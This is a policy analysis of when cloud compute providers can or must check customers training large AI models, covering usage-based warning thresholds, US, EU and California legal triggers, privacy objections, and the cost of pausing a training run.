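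Even a higher tier can leave a customer with little time. At 10^26 FLOP, customer A would have 73 days after the 80% warning, but customer B would have only 2.3 days, or 5.8 days after the 50% warning.

Egan and Heim expect few customers to end up near the threshold, which is a good reason to think that warnings will cause few unnecessary checks. But it doesn't mean there will be enough time to complete checks, because the customers who go well past the threshold often have the largest clusters, and they go from 50% to 100% of it the fastest.

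Fixed percentages suit customers tracking how much of their budget is left, but a provider needs to know how much time it has left to complete a check. The same 20% of a tier can last one customer a week and another an afternoon.

### Setting the warning by time

The provider could instead set a separate warning level for each customer. To complete a check that takes time V, it has to start while the customer is still at least V away from the tier. In that time the customer will use rV, so the latest safe moment is when its true total reaches T − rV. But if the provider's data are delayed by d, its records lag behind the true total by rd. The alert should therefore go out when the recorded total reaches

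T − r(V + d).

Google Cloud already gives customers similar advice about its spend caps. It suggests setting the cap slightly below the customer's real limit because its cost data lag behind use.

Customer A uses about 2.73 × 10^23 FLOP a day. With V at ten days and d at one day, the warning level is

10^25 − 11 × 2.73 × 10^23 ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about 70% of the tier. The customer reaches this level after 25.6 days, the provider's records show it a day later, and the check finishes just as the customer crosses the tier. That leaves no margin for a slow reply from a company registry, so in practice a provider would want to start earlier.

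Customer B uses 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the same formula gives

10^25 − 11 × 8.64 × 10^24 ≈ −8.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The provider would have to start the check almost nine days before the training run. The run has used no compute at that point, so no usage warning can come early enough.

These results depend heavily on the assumed length of the check, as the calculations below show. The calculations keep the one-day delay for customer A. For customer B, they give the latest time the check could start, whatever prompted it.

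| Length of check | Warning level for customer A | Latest start for customer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% of the tier | About 4 hours into the run |
| 3 days | 89% | About 2 days before the run |
| 10 days | 70% | About 9 days before the run |
| 30 days | 15% | About 29 days before the run |

Even if the check took only one day, the provider would have to start it four hours into customer B's run, when day-old records would not yet show that the run had started. Even with no metering delay, a usage trigger could work for customer B only if the check took less than about 28 hours.

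The formula gives a positive warning level only when the customer takes longer than V + d to reach the tier. With V + d assumed to be 11 days and a tier of 10^26 FLOP, this rules out usage triggers for anyone running more than about 26,600 H100s at 40% utilisation, or about 10,500 of customer B's faster chips. Customer B would reach that tier in 11.6 days, so the warning would have to go out at 5% of the tier, which is hardly different from checking the customer when it starts.

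AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all offer alerts based on forecast spending, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data before it can produce a forecast. Customer A would cross the tier less than two days after the first forecast, and customer B would have crossed it more than a month before that forecast. General budget forecasts have to allow for demand that varies by day and by season. A large training run is much steadier, so a provider could estimate r within hours by counting the chips in use.

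A sudden change in r is harder to handle. Suppose customer A doubles its cluster to 16,000 H100s on day 20, when it has used about 55% of the tier. At the old rate, its warning was due at 70%. At the new rate, it should have come at 40%, which the customer has already passed. The customer will now reach the end of the tier in 8.3 days, too soon to complete a ten-day check even if the provider notices the change at once. To be safe, the provider would have to calculate the warning from the highest rate the customer could reach without asking for more capacity. For a customer with a large unused quota, that warning might come very early in the run, or even a warning at the start might be too late.

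### What a meter catches and misses

Metering is most useful for customers who grow gradually. A meter that adds up an account's use would easily catch a customer who reserves 2,048 H100s in four blocks, each below the tier. This customer would take about 143 days to cross the threshold, so a warning at 80% would leave nearly 29 days, and under the ten-day assumption the provider could wait until 92%. The same applies to a company that adds on-demand machines month by month. Such customers may never place a single large order that the provider would notice, but they tend to use compute slowly enough for a usage warning to work.

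Metered usage also excludes quota that customers never use. It is less reliable for reservations because the bill includes idle hours. To correct the total usage, the provider would need data on how busy the chips were.

Customers can fake many of their personal details, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the records of what hardware they used and for how long, according to Heim and colleagues' survey of the data that providers collect. Providers can also usually tell whose use they are measuring because, according to Heim and Egan, different customers don't usually share an AI chip.

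Metering does not help if a customer divides its work among providers. A customer that uses 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at each of three providers uses 1.35 × 10^25 in total, but each provider records only 45% of the tier, just under the first of Egan and Heim's warnings. Providers that shared information only about customers who had triggered a warning would miss this one.

A more basic weakness is that chip-hours don't show what the chips are doing. A company that serves a popular chatbot from 8,000 H100s gets the same bill as one that trains a model on them. A low total rules out a large training run, but a high total shows only that the customer could have done one.

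To tell training from serving users, the provider needs other data. Heim and Egan expect training to show heavy traffic among a very large number of chips and little communication with the outside world, whereas a cluster serving users sends a steady stream of replies and may be quieter at night. In research that Heim and colleagues review, classifiers trained on technical data from more than 3,000 workloads distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer. Customers could also disguise their workloads, though this would probably slow them down. The provider can carry out an ownership check without knowing whether the customer is training a model or serving users.

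The last weakness is that a usage trigger acts after the customer has used the compute. By the time customer A reaches its 70% warning level, it has used about 4.9 million chip-hours. At the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the provider has sold it nearly $25 million of computing. If the check takes ten days and ends in a refusal, the customer will have used the full 10^25 FLOP. A well-timed warning can stop an unverified customer from exceeding the tier, but not from using the compute below it. This is acceptable if the regulator chose the tier as the most compute an unverified customer should have, but it works poorly if the aim is to keep certain customers from training large models at all.

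### The privacy objection

Some critics object to any monitoring of how customers use compute, because companies put valuable code and data on rented machines and a duty to monitor could turn providers into government informants. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, examines this objection under the US Constitution. Providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, and promise not to look at it. Lu argues that if the law made providers inspect encrypted data to check whether a model was dangerous, customers could claim that this was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Providers could object that being forced to write decryption software violated their First Amendment right to free speech.

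Egan and Heim give the usual reply, that a usage trigger needs only billing totals. A provider could know that customer A had used 70% of the tier without seeing the customer's code or data.

Lu's analysis largely supports this reply. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the numbers a person dialled, because the caller had given them to the phone company, which kept them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat records of compute purchases and use the same way, while continuing to protect encrypted content. A duty to report such records would probably also survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts are lenient about rules that make companies disclose plain facts. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers would be more vulnerable, because it calls for an opinion the provider may be unable to form.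 These predictions are uncertain. Lu notes that courts have not yet decided whether customers can reasonably expect privacy in data they store in the cloud, and more recent Supreme Court cases have given digital records more protection than *Smith* would suggest. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court took account of how much phone companies' location records reveal about a person's life.

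Billing totals reveal much less, but they may still be commercially sensitive, since a rival could infer from a sharp rise in a developer's chip-hours that a new model was coming. The provider already has this information, but reporting it to a government or sharing it with other providers would spread it further. Heim and Egan therefore want the government to keep such figures confidential and providers to compare their customer lists in encrypted form.

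The reply is weaker when a provider tries to find out what the chips are doing, because bills don't show network patterns or the activity of individual chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that collecting some kinds of technical data could expose details of a customer's data. A provider can avoid this problem by starting ownership checks based on chip-hours alone, but it will then have to check some companies that are only running chatbots.

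## When legal duties to check or report arise

Few laws or draft laws specify when a provider must check a customer or report a training run, and those that do differ widely on the timing. Two were in force in December 2026: Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, and a US export rule that had taken effect on 19 November. Neither requires a US provider to check a customer who wants to train a large model in a US data centre. The closest attempts to require this were a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 and California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that September.

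| Text | Event that starts the duty | Who must act | Deadline | Must service wait? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, section 7.302 | A foreign customer asks for an account | US cloud provider | Before the account opens | Normally yes | No |
| Commerce proposal, section 7.308 | A deal that could lead to a foreign customer training a large model of concern | US cloud provider | 15 days | No | No |
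| SB 1047, section 22604 | A customer uses enough compute to train a very large model | Operator of a large cluster | No number of days | Not expressly | No |
| AI Act, Article 52 | A model meets the compute threshold, or it becomes known that it will | Model developer | Two weeks | No | Yes |
| US export rule, section 744.24 | Chips go to, or change use in, a foreign data centre that serves Chinese and certain other companies above a set capacity | Chip seller or data-centre operator | Before the sale or change; 90 days for existing services | Yes, for new sales and changes of use | Yes |

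### Checks before an account opens

The Commerce proposal applied to "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. According to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, section 7.302 would have required US providers to verify every foreign customer before opening an account, regardless of how much compute the customer wanted and even for a free trial. A student in Toronto trying one small server would have gone through the same basic check as a foreign company about to rent 8,000 H100s.

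The provider would have collected the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and identified its beneficial owners. US customers would have been exempt, but only after the provider had established that they and all their beneficial owners were US persons, so in practice every customer would have had to answer some questions.

Opening an account comes before any quota request, reservation or contract, so this trigger gives the provider the most time. But the provider learns almost nothing about the customer's plans at that point, and what it does learn can be years old by the time the customer places a large order. The proposal partly addressed this by requiring customers to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and providers to re-verify customers' information periodically.

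Section 7.302 also required further information about some companies and their owners, but only if the provider couldn't verify the customer by its usual methods or doubted the customer's identity. The section covered the ordinary check well but had no trigger for an enhanced check based on volume, so a customer whose paperwork was in order could have grown from one server to 10,000 chips without one. It also let each provider decide how customers could use an account while verification was pending.

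### Reports of large training runs

Section 7.308 of the proposal covered AI training. A provider would have had to report to the Commerce Department whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, meaning one that results or could result in a foreign person training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal gave no FLOP figure for such models, and the department was to set the technical conditions later in separate interpretive rules.

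In one of the department's four examples, a foreign company proposes to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the two sign an agreement. The transaction counts before training starts because the planned model meets the technical conditions. If customers A and B were foreign companies that signed 30 days before training, their providers would have had to report them 15 days before it began. Commerce would then have had about 52 days before customer A reached 10^25 FLOP and about 16 days before customer B did.

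In another example, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in credits for its own computing infrastructure. The transaction counts if the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company intends to spend the credits on training such a model. This could start the duty even earlier than a reservation would, but the investor would have less information, since credits specify neither the chips nor the dates. At Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour, $35 million in credits would buy the 7 million chip-hours customer A needs to reach 10^25 FLOP, but the same credits could instead pay for years of serving a chatbot.

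The remaining two examples involve a US company that agrees to train a model for a foreign company. In the first, the planned model does not meet the technical conditions. After training starts, changes to the training procedure or new insights about the model's capabilities give the US company reason to believe that the model will meet those conditions, and the transaction becomes covered. The timing resembles that of a usage trigger, but new information about the model starts the duty, not a metered total. The US company would notice such changes because it is doing the training itself. A provider that just rents out machines might notice only a request for more chips or another month.

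In the last example, a third company owns the building that houses the machines. The US company doing the training has to report, not the building's owner.

### When the 15 days begin

The proposal gave providers 15 calendar days to report, counted from a covered transaction "occurring" or from the provider knowing that it had occurred. It did not specify which date applies if they differ. Since the duty to report depends on knowledge, the sensible reading is that a provider who signs a contract in March and learns its purpose in May has 15 days from the day it learned the purpose.

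The wording is also unclear about deals still under negotiation. The proposal defined a transaction as a transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", which suggests that a customer's offer could be enough. But the deadline ran from when a transaction had occurred. The signed-agreement example doesn't settle the question, because the customer in it both proposes and signs. A quota request probably wouldn't count under either reading, since asking for a higher limit transfers nothing of value. A paid reservation would count if the provider knew what it was for.

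The deadlines could conflict when a sale went through a foreign reseller. The reseller had 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to report to the US provider. The provider had to file the report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. A reseller that discovered the customer's purpose on day 25 would have had until day 40 to tell the provider, 10 days after the provider's own deadline.

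Fifteen days looks short given how much the report had to contain. The provider would have given the customer's identity and ultimate owner, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the security arrangements for the finished model. It would also have listed any security incidents from the past four years that had led to unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or source code. The provider would have had to get much of this from the customer.

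But 15 days is long for a fast training run. If new information made the transaction a covered one during training, customer A could use another 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP before the report was due. Customer B could use another 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than President Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for developers.

Section 7.308 would have required a report but would not itself have interrupted the customer's work. The provider could sign the contract, file its report and start the training run without waiting for a reply. If Commerce asked for more information, the provider had 15 days to answer, with no duty to stop service in the meantime. The section's only suspension provision applied to foreign resellers that continued to break the rules after a warning.

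Commerce would have needed other powers to stop a customer. Under section 7.307, it could have barred foreign persons it found using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, but providers would have had 180 days to comply. In that time customer A could perform 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The department could also have reviewed particular transactions under separate procedures.

### What counts as knowledge

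The proposal borrowed its definition of knowledge from US export rules. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains that the definition covers both positive knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if a company deliberately avoids finding out. Commerce asked for comments on every aspect of the proposal by 29 April 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024).

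There is a good case for this standard because it lets the duty begin as soon as the provider understands what the customer wants, which for a large contract may be months before the customer uses any compute. It also stops a provider from ignoring what its own staff have heard. If a sales team has spent weeks designing a 50,000-chip training cluster with a customer, the compliance department can't reasonably claim that it knew only what was on the invoice.

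The objection is that a provider often can't tell what a customer is training or whether the model would be dangerous. Heim and colleagues and Lu raise similar doubts. The words "could result" make the uncertainty worse, because almost any large cluster could train a large model. A cautious provider might report every big foreign customer, and Commerce would then have to pick out the training runs that mattered.

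Published technical conditions would have removed some of this uncertainty, because the provider could have compared an order with a numerical threshold instead of judging a model's abilities. But the provider still wouldn't have known whether the customer meant to train one large model or 20 small ones.

I think the knowledge standard works well for negotiated contracts but poorly for self-service orders. A foreign customer who reserves 2,048 H100s through a web console may never tell anyone what they are for. As a partial remedy, the proposal would have required each provider to certify its program every year and describe its procedures for identifying covered transactions and its tools for detecting large training runs. A provider that never asked customers about their plans would have had little to describe, but the proposal had no rule on when it had to ask.

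### The status of the proposal

The proposal never became binding. AGORA lists it as proposed but not finalised, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked only one of them in January 2025. The training reports in section 7.308 came from the revoked order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The identity checks in section 7.302 came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had issued in January 2021, at the end of his first term. Commerce could probably still finish the identity checks under that order, but a duty to report training runs would need a new legal basis.

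### Duties that depend on training compute

California's SB 1047 did make compute volume the trigger. Section 22604 applied to operators of computing clusters, which the bill defined as machines on a fast network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s in BF16, or about half as many in FP8. The operator had duties when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which for a newly trained model meant more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.

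The operator would then have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Unlike the Commerce proposal, the section applied to domestic as well as foreign customers.

The bill's wording is ambiguous about timing. The duty arose when a customer "utilizes" the compute, which sounds like a usage trigger. But the bill also called this person a "prospective customer" and required the operator to assess what the customer intended to do, which only makes sense before use. If a customer repeatedly used that much compute, the operator had to validate the customer's details and repeat the assessment before each use. The drafters probably wanted the first check to come before use as well. A provider that took "utilizes" literally and waited for its meter to show 10^26 FLOP would have checked customer B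 after nearly 12 days, when the customer could already have trained the model the assessment was meant to cover.

"Enough compute" also does not specify a time period. Any cluster that meets the bill's definition can eventually reach 10^26 FLOP, so an operator applying the test in advance would have had to assume how long the customer would use the cluster, as it would for a quota request. The section required operators to be able to shut down a customer's resources quickly, but did not require them to do so while an assessment was incomplete.

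The EU's AI Act avoids most of these problems by placing the duty on the developer. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore arise before training or after the compute has been used. A developer that decides on a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP knows at that point that the model will pass the threshold, so its two weeks may end before training starts. If a developer planned a smaller run and then extended it, the two weeks would start when it knew the extension would take the model over the threshold.

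A developer that waits until it has crossed the threshold can use a lot more compute in the two weeks it has to notify the Commission. By the deadline, customer A would have used about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and customer B about 1.3 × 10^26, which is 13 times the threshold. The developer doesn't have to pause training while the Commission considers the notification, and may argue in the notification that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it.

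Knowledge is a more reasonable test here than in section 7.308, because the developer plans the run itself. Article 52's "will be met" also requires more certainty than section 7.308's "could result". Because the duty depends on the model, it also covers developers that train on their own machines. However, Article 52 does not require a compute provider to check or report anything when a customer passes 10^25 FLOP.

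### The US export rule of November 2026

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, extended its rules to some cloud access. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop this by regulating the chips in those data centres.

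The new section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 chips or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed the threshold.

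This threshold measures speed, not total computation. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers companies far smaller than customer A. It is also much easier to apply than a FLOP tier, because the order shows how many chips the customer will be able to use and the data centre doesn't have to assume a duration, number format or level of utilisation. But a customer crosses the threshold as soon as it gets access, so metering can't give advance warning and the check has to happen before access.

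Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the test for a chip seller is what it knows at the time of the sale. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal, but BIS now says what a company must do to show that it lacks such knowledge. The seller has to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether Chinese or other restricted persons own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the seller must resolve this before proceeding with the sale. Under section 7.308, by contrast, service could continue.

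In earlier guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS already expected companies to investigate new customers and evaluate cloud providers before any transaction for the export or use of advanced chips. A separate January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case licensing of some chips for China. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that exporters must certify, among other things, that customer checks and remote-access safeguards are in place.

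The November rule also applies after delivery. If a foreign data centre later starts giving restricted companies access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, so the operator needs a licence. The operator needs one even if it had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company and then agrees to rent another 400 to a second. Neither customer exceeds the threshold alone, but BIS appears to count their access together, so the operator would need a licence before the second company started work. The operator therefore has to know who owns each customer when it signs the contract.

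The operator may also have to check who its customers are working for. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the licence requirement also applies when a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company. A customer could take on such work partway through a contract, and an ownership check at signing would not reveal it.

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to restricted companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that want to continue must have one by then or face future export restrictions. This suggests they can keep providing the service during the 90 days, though WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

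Since 2023, exporting advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China has required a licence. BIS now says that this requirement always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. It has told companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

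The two tests can give different results. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s stays below the new threshold but rents more than half of the compute. If it rents 1,000 out of 10,000, it exceeds the threshold with a tenth of the compute. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will no longer sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

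### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of its existing controls, which already restrict the sale of these chips to the same companies. But WilmerHale notes that BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation. The duty on chip sellers looks safer from legal challenge than the duty on data-centre operators, because selling chips involves shipping them, whereas a data centre can change customers without moving any chips.

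According to National Law Review's first article, the rule also doesn't cover compute rented in US data centres, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company that rents 8,000 H100s in Virginia is therefore outside section 744.24, although the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify the company.

The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not passed the Senate by mid-November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill. The Act would authorise BIS to regulate and license remote access, but rules that BIS has yet to write would probably determine when a provider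 had to check a customer.

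## What interrupting a legitimate training run costs

Most of the legal duties to check or report let the customer keep computing. If a provider instead stops a legitimate customer's training run until an enhanced check is complete, the run loses some work and the chips sit idle during the check. For any hold longer than a few hours, the idle time is by far the larger loss.

### How a run stops and restarts

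In a large training run, each chip processes its share of a batch of data, then all the chips combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. If one machine drops out, the others can't complete the update, so the whole job usually stops. A provider that suspended a tenth of customer A's 8,000 H100s would probably halt all of them, at least until the customer reorganised the job to run on fewer chips.

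Developers save checkpoints so that an interrupted run doesn't have to start again from nothing. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a checkpoint holds the model, the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model) and the run's position in the training data. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, describes a training job on a cluster of 504 B200 chips. During the main phase of training, the job saved a checkpoint about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Each save took an estimated 18 seconds and wrote about 1.3 terabytes.

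Restarting takes much longer than saving. The developer has to find working machines, start the software on them, reconnect the chips, load the checkpoint and redo any work done since. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, cites a figure of 1,000 seconds just to reconnect 2,048 GPUs. On Reflection's cluster of 6,144 chips, the median restart produced its first new training step after 9.7 minutes. The job typically needed 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%, so Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses about an hour in total.

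Some restarts also fail. In 19 of Reflection's attempts, the job crashed again before it returned to full speed. Lablup's system made 73 automatic retries in 12 series, and only four series ended in success. Its staff did worse when they restarted jobs by hand.

### Planned pauses and abrupt stops

How much work a customer loses to an interruption depends on how recently the run saved a checkpoint. Lablup examined 23 runs that ended abnormally and found that they lost 0.98 hours of work on average. Jobs that operators stopped shortly after a checkpoint lost three to six minutes, while those that failed unexpectedly later in the interval between checkpoints lost two to three hours.

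A provider that gives notice can keep its customer at the low end of that range. The customer saves a final checkpoint, which took less than a minute on Lablup's cluster, and then shuts the job down. If the provider cuts off the machines without warning, the customer loses all training progress since the last checkpoint.

Some developers now save their progress so often that they lose almost no work in an ordinary failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chinese technology company's system, which saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It gets this speed partly by keeping backup copies on other machines in the same cluster, which protects the job when a few machines fail. But if a provider abruptly switched off the whole cluster, any copies held in the machines' memory would disappear. The developer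 would have to go back to the last copy in permanent storage and could lose hours of work.

Advance notice gives the customer time to copy the checkpoint elsewhere. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a checkpoint the size of Lablup's would take about 17 minutes. A provider with strong evidence that a customer is hiding its owners may therefore prefer to stop the job without notice. If the customer is only waiting for a document from a company registry, stopping without notice destroys work for no benefit.

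### The direct cost

The direct cost of a full hold is

N × p × (h + s + w),

where N is the number of chips, p the price per chip-hour, h the length of the hold in hours, s the hours needed to restart and w the hours of work lost. A cap that left part of the cluster running would idle fewer chips. The formula assumes that someone pays for the chips throughout and that they do nothing else in the meantime.

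At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, customer A's 8,000 H100s cost $20,000 an hour. Fifteen minutes of lost work costs $5,000. A ten-day hold, the length of the check assumed earlier, costs $4.8 million. Customer A needs about 7 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, which cost roughly $17.5 million, and the hold adds about 27% to that.

In the table below, the restart and the lost work are set at one hour each, close to what Reflection and Lablup measured, and the length of the hold varies. All the results are calculated.

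| Length of hold | Direct cost to customer A at $2.50 | Part due to the hold itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $60,000 | 33% |
| 1 day | $520,000 | 92% |
| 3 days | $1.5 million | 97% |
| 10 days | $4.8 million | 99% |
| 30 days | $14.4 million | Over 99% |

A final checkpoint would save customer A up to $20,000 in each row. That matters for a one-hour hold but makes almost no difference to a ten-day hold. The provider can make a long hold much cheaper only by finishing the check sooner.

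Current prices are higher than $2.50. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at companies that specialise in renting AI chips stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a blended price of $2.82. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists AWS Capacity Blocks at $5.97. The next table recalculates customer A's figures at each price.

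| Price per chip-hour | 15 minutes of lost work | 10-day hold | Bill for reaching 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (illustrative) | $5,000 | $4.8 million | $17.5 million |
| $2.74 (transactions) | $5,480 | $5.3 million | $19.2 million |
| $2.82 (blended index) | $5,640 | $5.4 million | $19.7 million |
| $3.53 (advertised median) | $7,060 | $6.8 million | $24.7 million |
| $5.97 (AWS Capacity Blocks) | $11,940 | $11.5 million | $41.8 million |

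The transaction price is probably the best guide, because it reflects what customers paid rather than what sellers asked. A customer renting 8,000 chips, far more than Capacity Blocks allow, would negotiate its own price anyway.

The hold adds 27% at any price, because the percentage depends only on the length of the hold (ten days) relative to the time customer A needs to reach the tier (about 37 days). A less efficient run would take longer and cost more, so the same hold would add a smaller percentage. Reflection's chips achieved only 21% of their peak speed in steady pre-training, about half the figure assumed for customer A. At 21%, customer A would need about 70 days to reach the tier, and the hold would add 14%.

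A hold would add proportionally much more to customer B's bill. SemiAnalysis lists the B200, a chip of the same generation as customer B's, at $3.68 an hour. At that price, customer B's 100,000 chips would cost $368,000 an hour. It would pay about $10 million to reach 10^25 FLOP and about $88 million for a ten-day hold. Even if it was planning a run of 10^26 FLOP, the hold would add 86% to the bill. A late check therefore costs the most for the customers who leave the least time to act on a usage trigger.

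All of these figures exclude the salaries of engineers who have to wait and any income the developer loses from releasing its model later. A developer in a close race with its competitors might care more about the ten days than the money.

### Interruptions in real training runs

Large training runs stop often, and developers have become good at restarting them. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model, on up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that Meta still spent more than 90% of the time training, thanks to automated recovery.

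Later results are mixed. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance achieved up to 97% productive time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model, says the chips used to train it spent 93.4% of the run computing. Reflection's pre-training run on 6,144 chips lasted 21.9 days and needed 103 recoveries, and only 77.0% of that time contributed to the final model.

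| Run | Chips | Length | Interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 unexpected | Over 90% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | Three months | — | Up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | — | — | 93.4% |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 55 days | 23 abnormal stops | — |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 recoveries | 77.0% |

These percentages are self-reported, and developers don't all measure the same thing. Reflection's figure includes 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes. Without those days, the productive share would be about 83%. But the figure also counts the slow period after each restart as fully productive. After Reflection fixed several infrastructure problems, productive time rose to 92.3% over the last 3.4 days of the run.

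Wan and colleagues recorded ByteDance's more than 44,000 failures across 778,135 training jobs on the company's whole platform. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* places that figure alongside the 9,600-GPU run, as if all the failures had happened to that one job.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Lablup's job ran for an average of 56 hours between abnormal stops, while Reflection's recovered about every five hours. For a cluster the size of customer B's, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) assumes a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole job for ten minutes, the cluster would be training only 44% of the time. The paper proposes a method that lets most of the cluster continue while one part recovers, which would raise the figure to 80%. Both percentages are calculated, not measured in a completed training run.

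Google already does something similar when a group of chips fails. Its system continues on the remaining chips at about 97% of normal speed. Switching takes tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines used to take ten minutes or more.

Developers also stop jobs on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months, about 17% of all incidents, mostly to change code or data. Stops and restarts split one ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 separate runs in ten days. An hour's pause, with enough notice to save a checkpoint, would hardly be noticeable among so many interruptions.

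### Why recovery in minutes doesn't make a long hold cheap

These studies measure the restart (s) and the lost work (w) in the cost formula. They provide very little evidence about h, because developers try hard to keep it close to zero. The results therefore don't establish whether a training run can cope with a customer check.

Meta lost at most 5.4 days to all 419 interruptions combined. ByteDance lost about 2.7 days in three months, and Reflection lost about five in total, including the time it used the cluster for something else. Each company would have lost more time to one ten-day hold than to all its other interruptions put together. The hold would have reduced productive time from 97% to 87% for ByteDance, to 53% for Reflection, and to about 76% for Meta, if Meta's had been exactly 90% before.

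Developers can also recover quickly because a fault usually leaves most of the cluster intact. For a job on 1,024 machines, ByteDance keeps four spares ready, which is enough for all but about 1% of failures. In its extreme case, 32 machines fail at once. The remaining machines keep their software and their copies of recent checkpoints, so the system only has to replace the broken ones. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, reports that a job on 64 chips with spare machines and in-memory checkpoints resumed and redid its lost work within 88 seconds. In a hold, by contrast, the provider blocks all of the customer's machines at once, including the spares.

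Measured recovery times are still useful for judging very short holds. If a provider could confirm a customer's ownership in an hour, stopping the job would lose about as much training time as a few ordinary faults. A check that has to trace owners through several countries will take longer than that.

### Getting the chips back

The formula assumes that the customer's chips are still available when the check ends. They may be if the customer has a reservation and the provider leaves the machines idle for the whole hold, but a provider with other customers waiting has a good reason to rent the machines to them instead.

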